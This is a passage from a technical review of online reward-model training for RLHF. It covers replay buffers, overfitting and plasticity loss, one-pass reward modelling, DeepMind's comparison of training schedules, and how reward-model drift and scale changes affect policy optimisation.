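Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reached a more permissive conclusion in *RewardBench 2*. They trained reward models from several base models, including Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and varied the data, learning rate and number of epochs. In most categories of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They listed the best-scoring run for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of those runs had trained for two epochs.

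That is good evidence that a second epoch isn't always harmful, but weaker evidence that it helps, because the team varied several settings at once and selected each winner by its benchmark score. A fair test would change only the number of epochs and repeat each run with several seeds.

They also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models and found that multi-epoch training did not inherently hurt the results. This test probably couldn't detect slight overfitting, because reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they matched the policy's base model and prompts.

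Part of the disagreement may arise because Zhu and colleagues tracked loss, while RewardBench 2 mostly measures accuracy. Inflating a margin from 0.85 to 1.60 makes the loss worse but doesn't change the ranking, so accuracy stays the same. A second epoch could therefore improve the rankings and still make the probabilities less reliable. Whether a second epoch is worthwhile depends on how the system uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, but the size of the rewards also affects PPO.

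The number of labels matters too. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes a preference reward model trained for 30 epochs on feedback from just 2,835 examples. The team kept the checkpoint that ranked development pairs most accurately, which may have come before the final epoch.

All of these tests used fixed datasets. Training from an online buffer reuses old pairs while new ones arrive, and none of the tests measured how many times a pair can safely be used under those conditions.

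### When a network becomes worse at learning

Overfitting is poor prediction on new examples from the same source as the training data. Plasticity loss is a different problem, in which a network becomes less able to learn from later data. To test for it, researchers train a previously trained network and a fresh one on the same new data with the same training budget, then compare them. An overfitted network might recover quickly once better data arrives, whereas one that has lost plasticity would keep performing worse than the fresh one.

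The distinction affects what an engineer should do. Collecting more labels is a natural response to overfitting, but the labels would be partly wasted on a network that can no longer learn well from them.

Two influential studies examined this kind of damage, and neither tested language-model reward models.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied warm-starting in image classifiers. Warm-starting means continuing from weights learned on earlier data when new data arrives. They trained one network on half of a dataset until it converged and then on the whole dataset. They trained a second network on the whole dataset, starting from random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser.

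| Network and dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both halves came from the same distribution, so a change in the data can't have caused the gap. The warm-started ResNet fitted its training images as well as the other network did. Warm-starting barely hurt logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima to get stuck in.

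In a test closer to an online buffer, the team added 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per round and trained to convergence each time. The accuracy gap widened as data accumulated. Even a few epochs on the first half of the data lowered final accuracy. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as from a random start.

Ash and Adams noticed that new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already learned. A reward model should show a similar imbalance, because pairs it has learned have much smaller gradient weights than new pairs with a predicted preference near 50%. Ash and Adams's remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight in the network by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each round of training. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the network was as accurate as one trained from a random start,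 and it trained much faster. Shrinking only the last layer didn't solve the problem.

Their results may not carry over to a reward model built on a language model, because its initial weights come from pretraining. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, for example, only the scoring layer started from random values. Ash and Adams found that starting from weights learned on another dataset often helped when the new dataset was small, but could hurt when it was large. A few thousand preference pairs are a small dataset for a large pretrained network, so a refit should start from the pretrained weights. It is less clear whether weights already trained on earlier pairs make a good starting point.

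### Primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The paper uses "primacy bias" to mean overfitting to early experience in a way that harms later learning.

The most extreme test trained an agent to make a four-legged robot run. Before normal training began, the agent collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them, or 1,000 updates per point. It never recovered, even after collecting almost a million more data points.

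A second experiment tested whether the data or the network caused the poor performance. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly on the same task. The team then gave that agent's replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. This showed that the stored data was good enough and that the first agent did badly because its network could no longer learn from it.

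The team therefore tried resetting part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Agent and benchmark | What the reset replaced | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari | Last layer of five | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robot control | Whole network | 501 | 656 |
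| DrQ, robot control from images | Last three layers of seven | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when data was reused heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. Scores dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well did a lot of harm, because the reset layers then had no stored data to relearn from.

The effect is likely to be weaker in reward models, because their labels don't depend on their own predictions. The agents' training targets partly depend on the agents' own predictions, so an early error can distort later targets. The agents also collect their own data, so a poor agent collects poor data. Some of this feedback loop remains in RLHF, because the reward model influences the policy's responses and, in active systems such as SEA, which pairs are labeled.

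Recent work has found plasticity loss in language models, though again not in reward models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) followed models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings, through a sequence of training data and measured at intervals how efficiently each could adapt to a Vietnamese task outside that sequence. Models across this range became worse at adapting, and the smaller ones deteriorated earlier. Reward models with billions of parameters may therefore deteriorate later still, but that is a long extrapolation from models of these sizes.

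*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that too much supervised fine-tuning can also make a policy harder to improve with reinforcement learning. Its remedy is to merge the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and reset selected neurons. The same treatment might help a reward model after many incremental updates, but someone would need to test it.

### Ways to limit the damage

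Making fewer passes is the remedy that takes the least computation, but the reward model then learns less from each label. Under random sampling, some labels also go unused. If the buffer keeps every pair and only one pair is drawn for each new one added, about half the labels are never used. Training on every pair in each new batch avoids this. Lowering the learning rate instead keeps the extra passes but reduces the effect of each.

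Soft labels limit the reward model's confidence. The simplest kind, label smoothing, replaces every label of 1 with a fixed value such as 0.9, which stops the margin at 2.2. Because the value is the same for all pairs, it limits confidence on obvious choices but still allows too much on close ones. *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, part of the documentation for the open-source framework OpenRLHF, lists label smoothing as an option for DPO but not for reward models.

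Iterative smoothing adapts to each pair, but the system has to rescore the stored pairs and save their new labels. It also mixes the reward model's predictions into its own training data, which SEA avoids. This is less risky than using fully synthetic labels, since each soft label starts from a real judgement. But with $\beta = 0.7$, the judge's original choice makes up under 3% of the label after three updates. A buffer should keep the original label next to the soft one so that later training can restart from it.

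Penalties also give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. In the single-pair example, adding $0.1\Delta^2$ to the loss stops the margin at 1.18, however often training repeats the pair. SEA's pull towards its initial weights restrains the network similarly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty and proves that the best predicted probability then lies strictly between 0 and 1. A penalty needs tuning, and one of fixed strength will keep limiting the margin even for preferences that many labels support.

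Freezing the backbone, the large pretrained network beneath the scoring layers, leaves fewer trainable weights to memorise pairs and reduces the compute needed for each pass. But the scoring layers can then use only the distinctions that the backbone already represents, which may not include everything the judges care about. The model can also still overfit, as Dwaracherla and colleagues found with a frozen network.

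Resetting the reward model deals with both memorised pairs and lost plasticity, but the model must then train on much of the buffer again before its scores are useful. A policy that kept learning in the meantime would be trained on bad rewards. It is safer to train the replacement separately and switch only when it predicts new choices at least as well as the current model. This requires memory for two reward models and a buffer with enough history to train one from the start. Resetting only the scoring layer requires less retraining, but would leave anything the backbone has memorised in place.

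### Stopping by accuracy on the newest pairs

Most of these remedies have a setting to tune, so an engineer needs a test that shows when reuse has gone too far. The most relevant test data is the next batch of labels. Before any new pair enters training, the current reward model predicts the judge's choice, and the system records the model's accuracy and loss. The pairs then go into the buffer, so no labels have to be withheld from training.

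Recording both loss and accuracy helps to identify the problem. If loss rises while accuracy holds steady, the margins have probably grown too large. If accuracy falls as well, the reward model is ranking more pairs wrongly.

The result from a single round is noisy. With 128 pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and averaging over ten rounds reduces it to 1.3. The test can guide only the next round's training. Choosing a stopping point within the current round would require holding back some of the new pairs until training finished, which would delay their use.

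Accuracy can fall because of overfitting, but also because the policy has changed or its two responses have become harder to tell apart. To check, one can train a second reward model for fewer steps per round and test both on the same new pairs. If the second model is more accurate, reuse is the likely cause. The second model takes extra compute, although a pair of smaller models could give an early warning.

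Active selection also makes accuracy harder to measure. SEA sends the judge pairs on which its heads disagree, so accuracy on those pairs will look poor even if the reward model is good. Choosing a few pairs at random in each round would give a fairer estimate, but some labels would be less informative.

Testing on a random held-out slice of the buffer, the standard method for a fixed dataset, can hide a serious failure in an online system. After 390 rounds of equal size, the latest ten rounds make up only 2.6% of a buffer that keeps every pair. Suppose the reward model is 75% accurate on older pairs but only 55% accurate on those ten rounds. Its accuracy on the random slice would be 74.5%, only half a percentage point below its accuracy on the older pairs.

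The slice has the same weakness even when the buffer holds only recent pairs. Its pairs come from rounds that the reward model has already trained on, so they share those rounds' policy versions and habits of phrasing. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models were far less accurate on the next batch than on held-out pairs from the batch they had trained on.

Random splitting can also put one pair from a prompt in the training set and another in the test set. If the two pairs share a response, the reward model has already trained on half of the test pair. Ouyang and colleagues avoided a broader form of this leak by assigning all of each user's prompts to either training, validation or test data. A preference buffer needs to be split at least by prompt, and the newest pairs need to be scored separately.

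## Updating the reward model without replay

If a reward model trains on each pair once, in the round that produced it, every pair has a sample age of zero and a reuse count of one. This avoids errors from stale pairs and keeps the model from memorising labels through repetition. But one gradient step may learn too little from an expensive label, and later updates may erase what the model learned from earlier pairs. Two recent designs address these risks. One keeps a running summary of past pairs instead of the pairs themselves. The other keeps no record of past pairs and relies on frequent updates and well-chosen comparisons.

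### Why refitting gets more expensive

In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid the growing amount of computation that refits require. Refitting at round $t$ means finding the weights that minimise the total Bradley-Terry loss over all $t$ pairs collected so far (maximum likelihood estimation). No formula gives those weights directly, so an optimiser has to pass over the data repeatedly.

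According to an earlier version of the paper, *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, each pass of a refit covers all $t$ pairs, and it takes about $\log t$ passes to make the optimisation error negligible. A refit therefore takes $O(t \log t)$ time and $O(t)$ storage, where $O(\cdot)$ means "grows in proportion to". If one pair arrives per round, refitting every round for 10,000 rounds, even with a single pass each time, means processing about 50 million pairs, counting repeats. A method that uses each pair once processes only 10,000.

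### The one-pass algorithm

The method assumes that the reward is linear in a fixed set of features:

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y)^\top \theta.$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is a list of $D$ numerical features describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ holds the $D$ weights to be learned. The features can come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, in which case $\theta$ holds the weights of a new last layer.

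The algorithm keeps only the current weights $\theta_t$ and a $D \times D$ matrix $M_t$. It starts with $\theta_1 = 0$ and $M_1 = \lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix. When pair $t$ arrives, with label $c_t = 1$ if the judge chose the first response and 0 otherwise, the update runs as follows:

1. Subtract the second response's features from the first's to get $z_t$, and predict the probability that the first wins, $p_t = \sigma(z_t^\top\theta_t)$.
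2. Compute the gradient of the loss, $g_t = (p_t - c_t)\,z_t$.
3. Add the new pair's curvature to the running matrix to get a temporary one, $\tilde M_t = M_t + \eta\,p_t(1-p_t)\,z_t z_t^\top$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Take a step scaled by the inverse of that matrix, $\theta' = \theta_t - \eta\,\tilde M_t^{-1} g_t$.
5. If $\theta'$ falls outside the allowed range of weights, move it to the nearest allowed point, with distance measured by $\tilde M_t$. The result is $\theta_{t+1}$.
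6. Recompute the predicted probability with the new weights, call it $q_t$, and set $M_{t+1} = M_t + q_t(1-q_t)\,z_t z_t^\top$.

The system can then delete the pair. No step involves earlier pairs, so the thousandth update costs the same as the first.

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. A pair adds the most curvature when its predicted probability is near 0.5, and very little when its margin is 4. Summing the curvature from past pairs over the run gives a matrix that shows how tightly those pairs constrain each combination of weights.

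Suppose there are two features, length and emoji use, and set $\lambda = \eta = 1$. In the first 100 pairs, the responses differed only in length, and judges chose the longer one 70% of the time. The length weight is near 0.85, and each pair has added about 0.21 to the matrix, so the entry for length is about 22. One more vote for the shorter response moves the length weight by $0.70/22.2$, or 0.03. If the next pair differs only in emoji use, the entry for emojis is still 1 before the vote, so the vote moves the emoji weight by $0.50/1.25$, or 0.40. After 10,000 pairs that differ only in length, a vote for the shorter response would move the length weight by only 0.0003.

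The matrix therefore serves one purpose of a buffer, keeping new pairs from overwriting well-supported weights, while still letting the model learn about features it has rarely seen.

### Old pairs still count

Pairs still influence the current weights after they are deleted. If every pair has the same curvature, the influence of pair $s$ is roughly proportional to $s^{\eta-1}$. With $\eta = 1$, all pairs count equally, as they would in a refit on the full history. With $\eta = 2$, the newest pair counts about twice as much as the average one, and the average age, weighted by influence, falls from half the length of the run to a third. The step size therefore acts much like recency weighting in a buffer. The paper's theory uses $\eta$ above 1.3, which favours recent pairs.

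One-pass training should therefore share some weaknesses of a buffer that never removes anything. If the annotation guidelines change, labels made under the old ones keep affecting the weights. An engineer with a buffer could find those labels and refit without them, but the matrix and weights don't record what each pair contributed.

The summary also depends on the features staying fixed. If training changes the transformer, $M_t$ describes features the transformer no longer produces, whereas buffered text can be run through the updated transformer. Li and colleagues leave the problem of changing features to future work. The approach suits a design like SEA, whose transformer is frozen, better than one that trains the whole reward model, although SEA's heads aren't linear either.

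### What the theory guarantees

The main guarantee is a bound on the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, $\theta^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds in every round at once:

$$\sqrt{(\theta^*-\theta_t)^\top M_t\,(\theta^*-\theta_t)} \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{D}\,\big(\log(t/\delta)\big)^2\right).$$

The right-hand side grows very slowly, while $M_t$ grows with each informative pair. The possible error therefore shrinks in directions the data cover but can stay large in others.

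Earlier analyses of maximum likelihood gave error bounds that grow with a constant $\kappa$, the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. If no margin can exceed 4, $\kappa$ is about 57, and if margins can reach 8, it is nearly 3,000. Li and colleagues improve the bound by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, which is about 7.5 in the first case and 55 in the second. Their result shows that, for a linear reward, a single pass needn't lose much accuracy. It doesn't show that a refit would do worse, because it compares only upper limits on the error.

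Three further theorems cover different ways of collecting pairs:

- If the system has no control over which pairs it gets, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward depends on how well the pairs cover the responses that the best policy would give.
- If the system asks about the most uncertain pair each time, the shortfall after $T$ labels is at most of order $D\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving that limit takes about four times as many labels. An earlier method that refits every round has the same guarantee.
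- If users see both responses, as in a live product, the total shortfall grows at most in proportion to $D\sqrt{\kappa T}$, so the average per round tends towards zero.

All of this requires one set of linear weights to describe the judge's preferences for every response. This condition fails in the length example, where a reward linear in length couldn't fit both short and long responses, and it also fails when judges change their standards.

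### Scaling the method to a large model

The exact update takes a lot of memory and computation even for just the last layer of a language model. Li and colleagues use $D = 4{,}096$ features, so the matrix has nearly 17 million entries and takes as much memory as the feature differences of 4,096 stored pairs. Inverting it from scratch takes time proportional to $D^3$. Because each pair changes the matrix in a simple way, a standard formula can update the inverse in time proportional to $D^2$, but Li and colleagues judged even that too slow.

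The practical version never builds the matrix. Step 4 needs only the vector $v$ that solves $\tilde M_t v = g_t$, which the conjugate gradient method can find by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by trial vectors. Automatic differentiation, which neural-network software already uses to compute gradients, can produce each of these Hessian-vector products directly, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

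Computing exact products with $\tilde M_t$ would require the curvature of every past pair. The practical version uses only the curvature of the current loss and adds a damping term, $\lambda_t v$, in place of the curvature of past pairs. The damping strength $\lambda_t$ rises during training up to a maximum, which makes later steps smaller.

This approximation loses most of what the running matrix was for. In the example, the matrix made steps small for length and left them large for emojis. Damping shrinks both equally. With one pair at a time and a linear reward, the practical step works out as

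$$v = \frac{p_t-c_t}{\lambda_t + p_t(1-p_t)\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2}\;z_t,$$

which points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient and differs only in length. A batch of several pairs brings back some scaling by direction, but only from the pairs in that batch. The large-model experiments are therefore a test of single-pass training with carefully sized steps, and only weakly a test of a summary that replaces the buffer.

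### Results with Llama and Qwen

The team built reward models on the openly available language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first test, they trained on 30,000 randomly chosen pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts. The one-pass method reached a lower loss and higher accuracy on held-out pairs than maximum likelihood trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A better-tuned optimiser might have narrowed that gap.

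A second test limited each method to 6,400 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen either at random or by an active rule. In theory, the active rule should pick the pair with the highest uncertainty as measured by the matrix, but in practice the system ranks several responses with the reward model and picks the highest and the lowest.

| Model and choice of pairs | Accuracy, maximum likelihood | Accuracy, one pass | Time, maximum likelihood | Time, one pass |
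|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 69.5% | 69.0% | 4,876 s | 1,456 s |
| Llama, active | 69.8% | 70.4% | 4,982 s | 1,489 s |
| Qwen, random | 67.4% | 66.8% | 4,653 s | 1,312 s |
| Qwen, active | 67.3% | 67.1% | 4,701 s | 1,325 s |

One-pass training was 3.3 to 3.5 times as fast. Its accuracy was slightly lower in three of the four comparisons and slightly higher in the other, and every gap was about the size of the reported variation between runs. For these models, training in a single pass seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all.

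If 6,400 pairs arrive in 100 equal batches and the model is refitted on all pairs so far after each batch, even one pass per refit processes about 50 times as much data as training on each batch once. The time saved is much smaller than this difference might suggest, so either the baseline refitted less often or other work took up most of the time.

A third test split the data into 20 chunks and processed them in order, to imitate a deployed system that learns from its users. The one-pass reward model was again competitive with maximum likelihood. But the first two tests drew their pairs from fixed datasets, so the responses didn't change as the policy improved. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a reward model trained on each pair only once loses accuracy on earlier kinds of response as the policy changes.

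### Four schedules at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues tested single-use training with a changing policy and no summary of past pairs. Their policy started as a Gemma model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. Each reward model used the same transformer with a new scoring head, and training updated the whole network. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks. The team kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

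The simulated rater scored each response, turned the two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and drew its choice at random with that probability, so its labels were noisy, unlike those of SEA's main oracle. To evaluate a policy, the team compared its answers with the starting model's and averaged the rater's probabilities to get a win rate.

The experiment had four arms:

| Arm | Policy that writes the labelled responses | How the reward model trains | Pair sent to the rater |
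|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | One pass over all batches | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest refit | A new model every 400 batches, with one pass over all batches so far | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy | One step on each new batch | Two chosen at random from sixteen |
| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy | One step on each new batch, plus one for each extra head | The two of sixteen whose predicted result is most uncertain |

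The periodic arm stores every pair, but each refit starts from the initial weights, so no reward model trains on the same pair twice. All four arms therefore avoid overfitting from repeated passes, and the experiment doesn't measure how many times a pair can be reused before the reward model overfits.

In the fourth arm, a hundred extra heads estimate uncertainty. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one fixed at its random initial weights and one trained on the labels. The fixed network keeps the heads from agreeing where they have little data, which SEA does by penalizing distance from the initial weights. For each prompt, the system considers all 120 pairs among sixteen responses and picks the one on which the heads' predictions vary most.

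In one example from the paper, the model was asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The rule avoids pairs like this, whose label would teach the reward model almost nothing about quality. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The uncertainty-guided arm matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. This took about 300 reward-model steps, one for each batch of 64 pairs.

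The team also tried training the policy directly on the rater's choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online arm. A reward model can score many responses that no rater has seen, so a label used only once to train it can still affect many policy updates.

The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each arm's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

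$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen to match the results. The fitted curves suggest that a million labels in the uncertainty-guided arm would match a billion offline. The offline data stop at 200,000 labels, so this extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If either levels off earlier, the projected gain could be very different.

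### Policy collapse and the affirmative nudge

In these experiments, the policy trained with earlier online algorithms improved for a while, and then its win rate collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse avoided the damage, and a lower learning rate delayed the collapse, but both gave worse results than the team's final method.

That method adds a small constant to the policy's training signal. For a pair of responses, let $p$ be the reward model's probability that the first beats the second. The original rule changes the log-probability of the first response in proportion to $p - \tfrac12$. The system processes each pair in both orders, so it pushes the better response up and the worse one down equally hard. The new signal is

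$$p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that the paper calls an affirmative nudge. Take $\varepsilon = 0.05$ as an illustration. If $p = 0.7$, the signals change from 0.20 and −0.20 to 0.25 and −0.15. If $p = 0.52$, they change from 0.02 and −0.02 to 0.07 and 0.03, so the policy becomes more likely to produce both responses.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. In the simplest policy-gradient methods it would make no difference on average, because the effects of a constant cancel out over responses sampled from the policy itself. Here they may not cancel, because the system samples each word-piece from only the five likeliest candidates and mostly trains on the best and worst of sixteen responses. The nudge may therefore keep probability on text that is already likely under the policy. Without it, pushing down bad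 responses could shift probability towards text that the system never samples and the reward model never scores. This explanation is a guess based on the form of the update, and Asghari and colleagues don't test it.

The remedy changes only the policy's update. The reward model still trains on each batch once, so the team stopped the collapse without replaying old pairs. But errors in the reward model may have contributed to the collapse, since a policy can collapse by exploiting them. A reward model that also trained on older pairs might have made fewer errors.

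### The cost of refits and the cost of replay

Refitting is expensive mainly because each refit repeats the work of all the earlier ones. In the periodic arm, the first refit covers 400 batches, the second 800 and the seventh 2,800. Together the seven refits need

$$400 \times (1+2+\dots+7) = 11{,}200$$

batch updates, four times the 2,800 needed to use each batch once. The policy also restarts from its initial weights each time, so its training cost grows in the same way. The table shows how many reward-model updates different schedules would need over 2,800 batches.

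| Schedule | Batch updates | Multiple of a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch once, no refits | 2,800 | 1 |
| Refit every 400 batches | 11,200 | 4 |
| Each batch once, plus five replayed batches per new batch | 16,800 | 6 |
| Refit every 100 batches | 40,600 | 14.5 |
| Refit after every batch | 3,921,400 | 1,400.5 |

Asghari and colleagues say that periodic training improves with more frequent refits, but that the computation becomes onerous. Incremental updates remove this trade-off, but they carry the risks of warm-starting because neither the online reward model nor the one-pass method ever resets to its initial weights.

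Unlike frequent refits, replay takes the same amount of computation each round. In the online arms, the reward model scores 2,048 responses per round and trains on 128. Training on a response takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so an extra batch of old pairs would add less than a fifth of the computation already used for scoring, and a smaller share still if generation is included. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to avoid frequent refits but a weak reason to avoid a small amount of replay.

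### The comparison nobody ran

The arms differ in more than whether they store pairs. Unlike the periodic arm, the online arm updates both networks continuously and adds the nudge. It trains the policy on high- and low-scoring responses chosen from sixteen, while the periodic arm uses two random ones. It also gives the policy four times as many ordered pairs per batch of labels. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues say they don't provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results, which makes it harder to separate the causes.

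The comparison between the two online arms has fewer confounds, because they differ mainly in how the system chooses pairs. The uncertainty-guided arm also uses a larger scoring head, but the team found that such a head didn't help the other arms. The comparison supports active selection but doesn't test replay, because both arms use each pair once.

No arm adds a buffer to the online learner, so the experiment shows that a system can get strong results without replay, but not whether replay would improve them. Replay might help, because Infomax, which chooses pairs by nearly the same rule as the uncertainty-guided arm, benefited from extra gradient steps in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues. But their network was frozen and their policy never changed, so the result may not carry over to a nine-billion-parameter reward model that trains throughout.

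A direct test of replay would add one batch of stored pairs to each reward-model update in the uncertainty-guided arm and change nothing else. It would also need a control that takes a second step on the new batch, because any improvement could come from the extra training rather than the older pairs.

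## How a changing reward model affects the policy

In standard RLHF, the preference buffer affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. Updating the reward model is meant to improve how it ranks responses, but it can also shift every score for a prompt or widen the gaps between them. Either change can affect how the policy trains, even if the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

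### Shifts the loss can't detect

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so this constant can drift as the shared weights learn from other prompts.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a constant per prompt have the same optimal policy when training maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Drift of this kind in the reward model therefore does not change the optimal policy, but the policy approaches that optimum through many noisy steps, and a shifted score can make each step noisier.

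The size of this effect depends on the baseline. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually subtract a baseline from each response's reward to get its advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and a reward-model update then adds 2 to all their scores.

| Response | Score before | Score after | Advantage, using the mean of the current scores | Advantage, using a value network that still predicts 2.5 |
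|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If the scores of all four responses rise by 2, their mean also rises by 2, so subtracting the mean cancels the shift. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, computes its baseline this way. PPO's baseline usually comes from a value network, which learns from past rewards to predict a response's reward. Until that network adjusts to the shift, training makes all four responses more likely, including the worst.

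The extra push cancels out when averaged over many samples, because the policy can't make every response more likely at once. But a single batch contains only a few responses per prompt, so the push acts as noise. In the example, the mean squared advantage rises from 1.25 to 5.25. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the value network takes 22 updates to get within 0.2 of the new level.

Rafailov and colleagues describe a related instability, in which the policy's gradient can have high variance without a suitable baseline, even though the baseline doesn't change the optimal policy. A value network can learn the baseline, but it can be hard to train. They note that earlier work instead subtracted the score of a human-written response to the same prompt. That also cancels the shift, provided the current reward model scores both responses.

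A group baseline works only if one version of the reward model scores the whole group. Suppose the update arrives after the system has scored C and D but before it scores A and B. The scores for A, B, C and D are then 3, 4, 3 and 4, so A, the worst response, ties with C, and B ties with D, the best. This could happen in asynchronous training, where generation and policy updates run at the same time. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO has to wait for every response in a group, so the ones that finish early grow stale. Scoring the group together once it is complete avoids mixed scores, but the early responses still have to wait for the rest.

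### A larger reward scale loosens the penalty

Stretching the gaps between scores has a more lasting effect, because it changes the optimal policy. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, usually the model before RLHF, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty that holds the policy near it. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

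where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A per-prompt constant multiplies every term and disappears into $Z(x)$. Doubling the reward does not disappear:

$$e^{\,2r(x,y)/\beta} = e^{\,r(x,y)/(\beta/2)}.$$

Doubling every score is therefore the same as halving the penalty.

Repeated training on stored pairs can stretch the scores in this way because it inflates margins. For the pair on which 70% of judges agree, the correct margin is 0.85, but five uses of one majority label raised it to 1.60. With $\beta = 0.5$, the correct margin multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 5.5, and the inflated margin multiplies them by 24.5. Cutting $\beta$ to 0.27 while keeping the correct margin would have the same effect.

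The policy's distance from the reference grows faster than the scale. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference is

$$\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, raising $s$ from 1 to 2 raises the divergence from 50 to 200 nats. Real scores aren't exactly normal and real policies usually stop short of the optimum, so these figures only indicate the trend. But the gold-model scores of Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies fell below zero at roughly 200 nats.

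This change is easy to miss because the configured value of $\beta$ stays the same, and so does the reward model's accuracy if the ranking hasn't changed. The policy's average reward also goes up, which looks like progress. An engineer can detect the problem by measuring the policy's KL divergence from the reference and the spread of the reward model's scores on a fixed set of responses. If that spread doubles while the ranking stays the same, the engineer can halve the scores or double $\beta$.

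Some growth in scale is expected, because a new reward model starts with margins near zero and they should widen as it learns. Comparing its predicted probabilities with the judge's choices on new pairs shows whether the wider margins are justified. The scale can also shrink, for example when a refit includes many recent pairs that judges found hard to separate. The policy will then stay closer to the reference than intended.

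Some policy updates limit the effect of the reward model's scale. Asghari and colleagues replace the raw scores with the predicted probability that one response beats another, minus one half. Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels, and the signal can't exceed one half. Inflating the margin between two responses from 0.85 to 1.60 raises the signal from 0.20 to 0.33, whereas a signal proportional to the margin would nearly double. They then add a small nudge to the signal, because their online policies collapsed without it.

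### When stored scores go out of date

The scores in the rollout buffer go out of date whenever the reward model changes. This matters most when new labels have just corrected a mistake. Suppose the reward model gave a flattering but wrong answer a score of 5, and training on new labels lowers that score to 1. If the policy trains on the stored 5, it keeps learning a fault that the judges have already identified.

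Re-scoring fixes this by passing the stored text through the current reward model and recomputing the baseline and advantage. It skips generation, which is usually the slow part. Scoring responses only as they enter a training batch also avoids re-scoring ones that are never used again. However, re-scoring can't make an old response resemble the current policy's outputs.

The order of updates within a round also affects the policy. If the reward model trains on the round's new labels before scoring that round's responses, the policy benefits from those labels immediately. If the policy trains first, it is always one round of corrections behind. Training the reward model first makes policy training wait for the judges, which may be acceptable with an automatic judge but slow with human ones.

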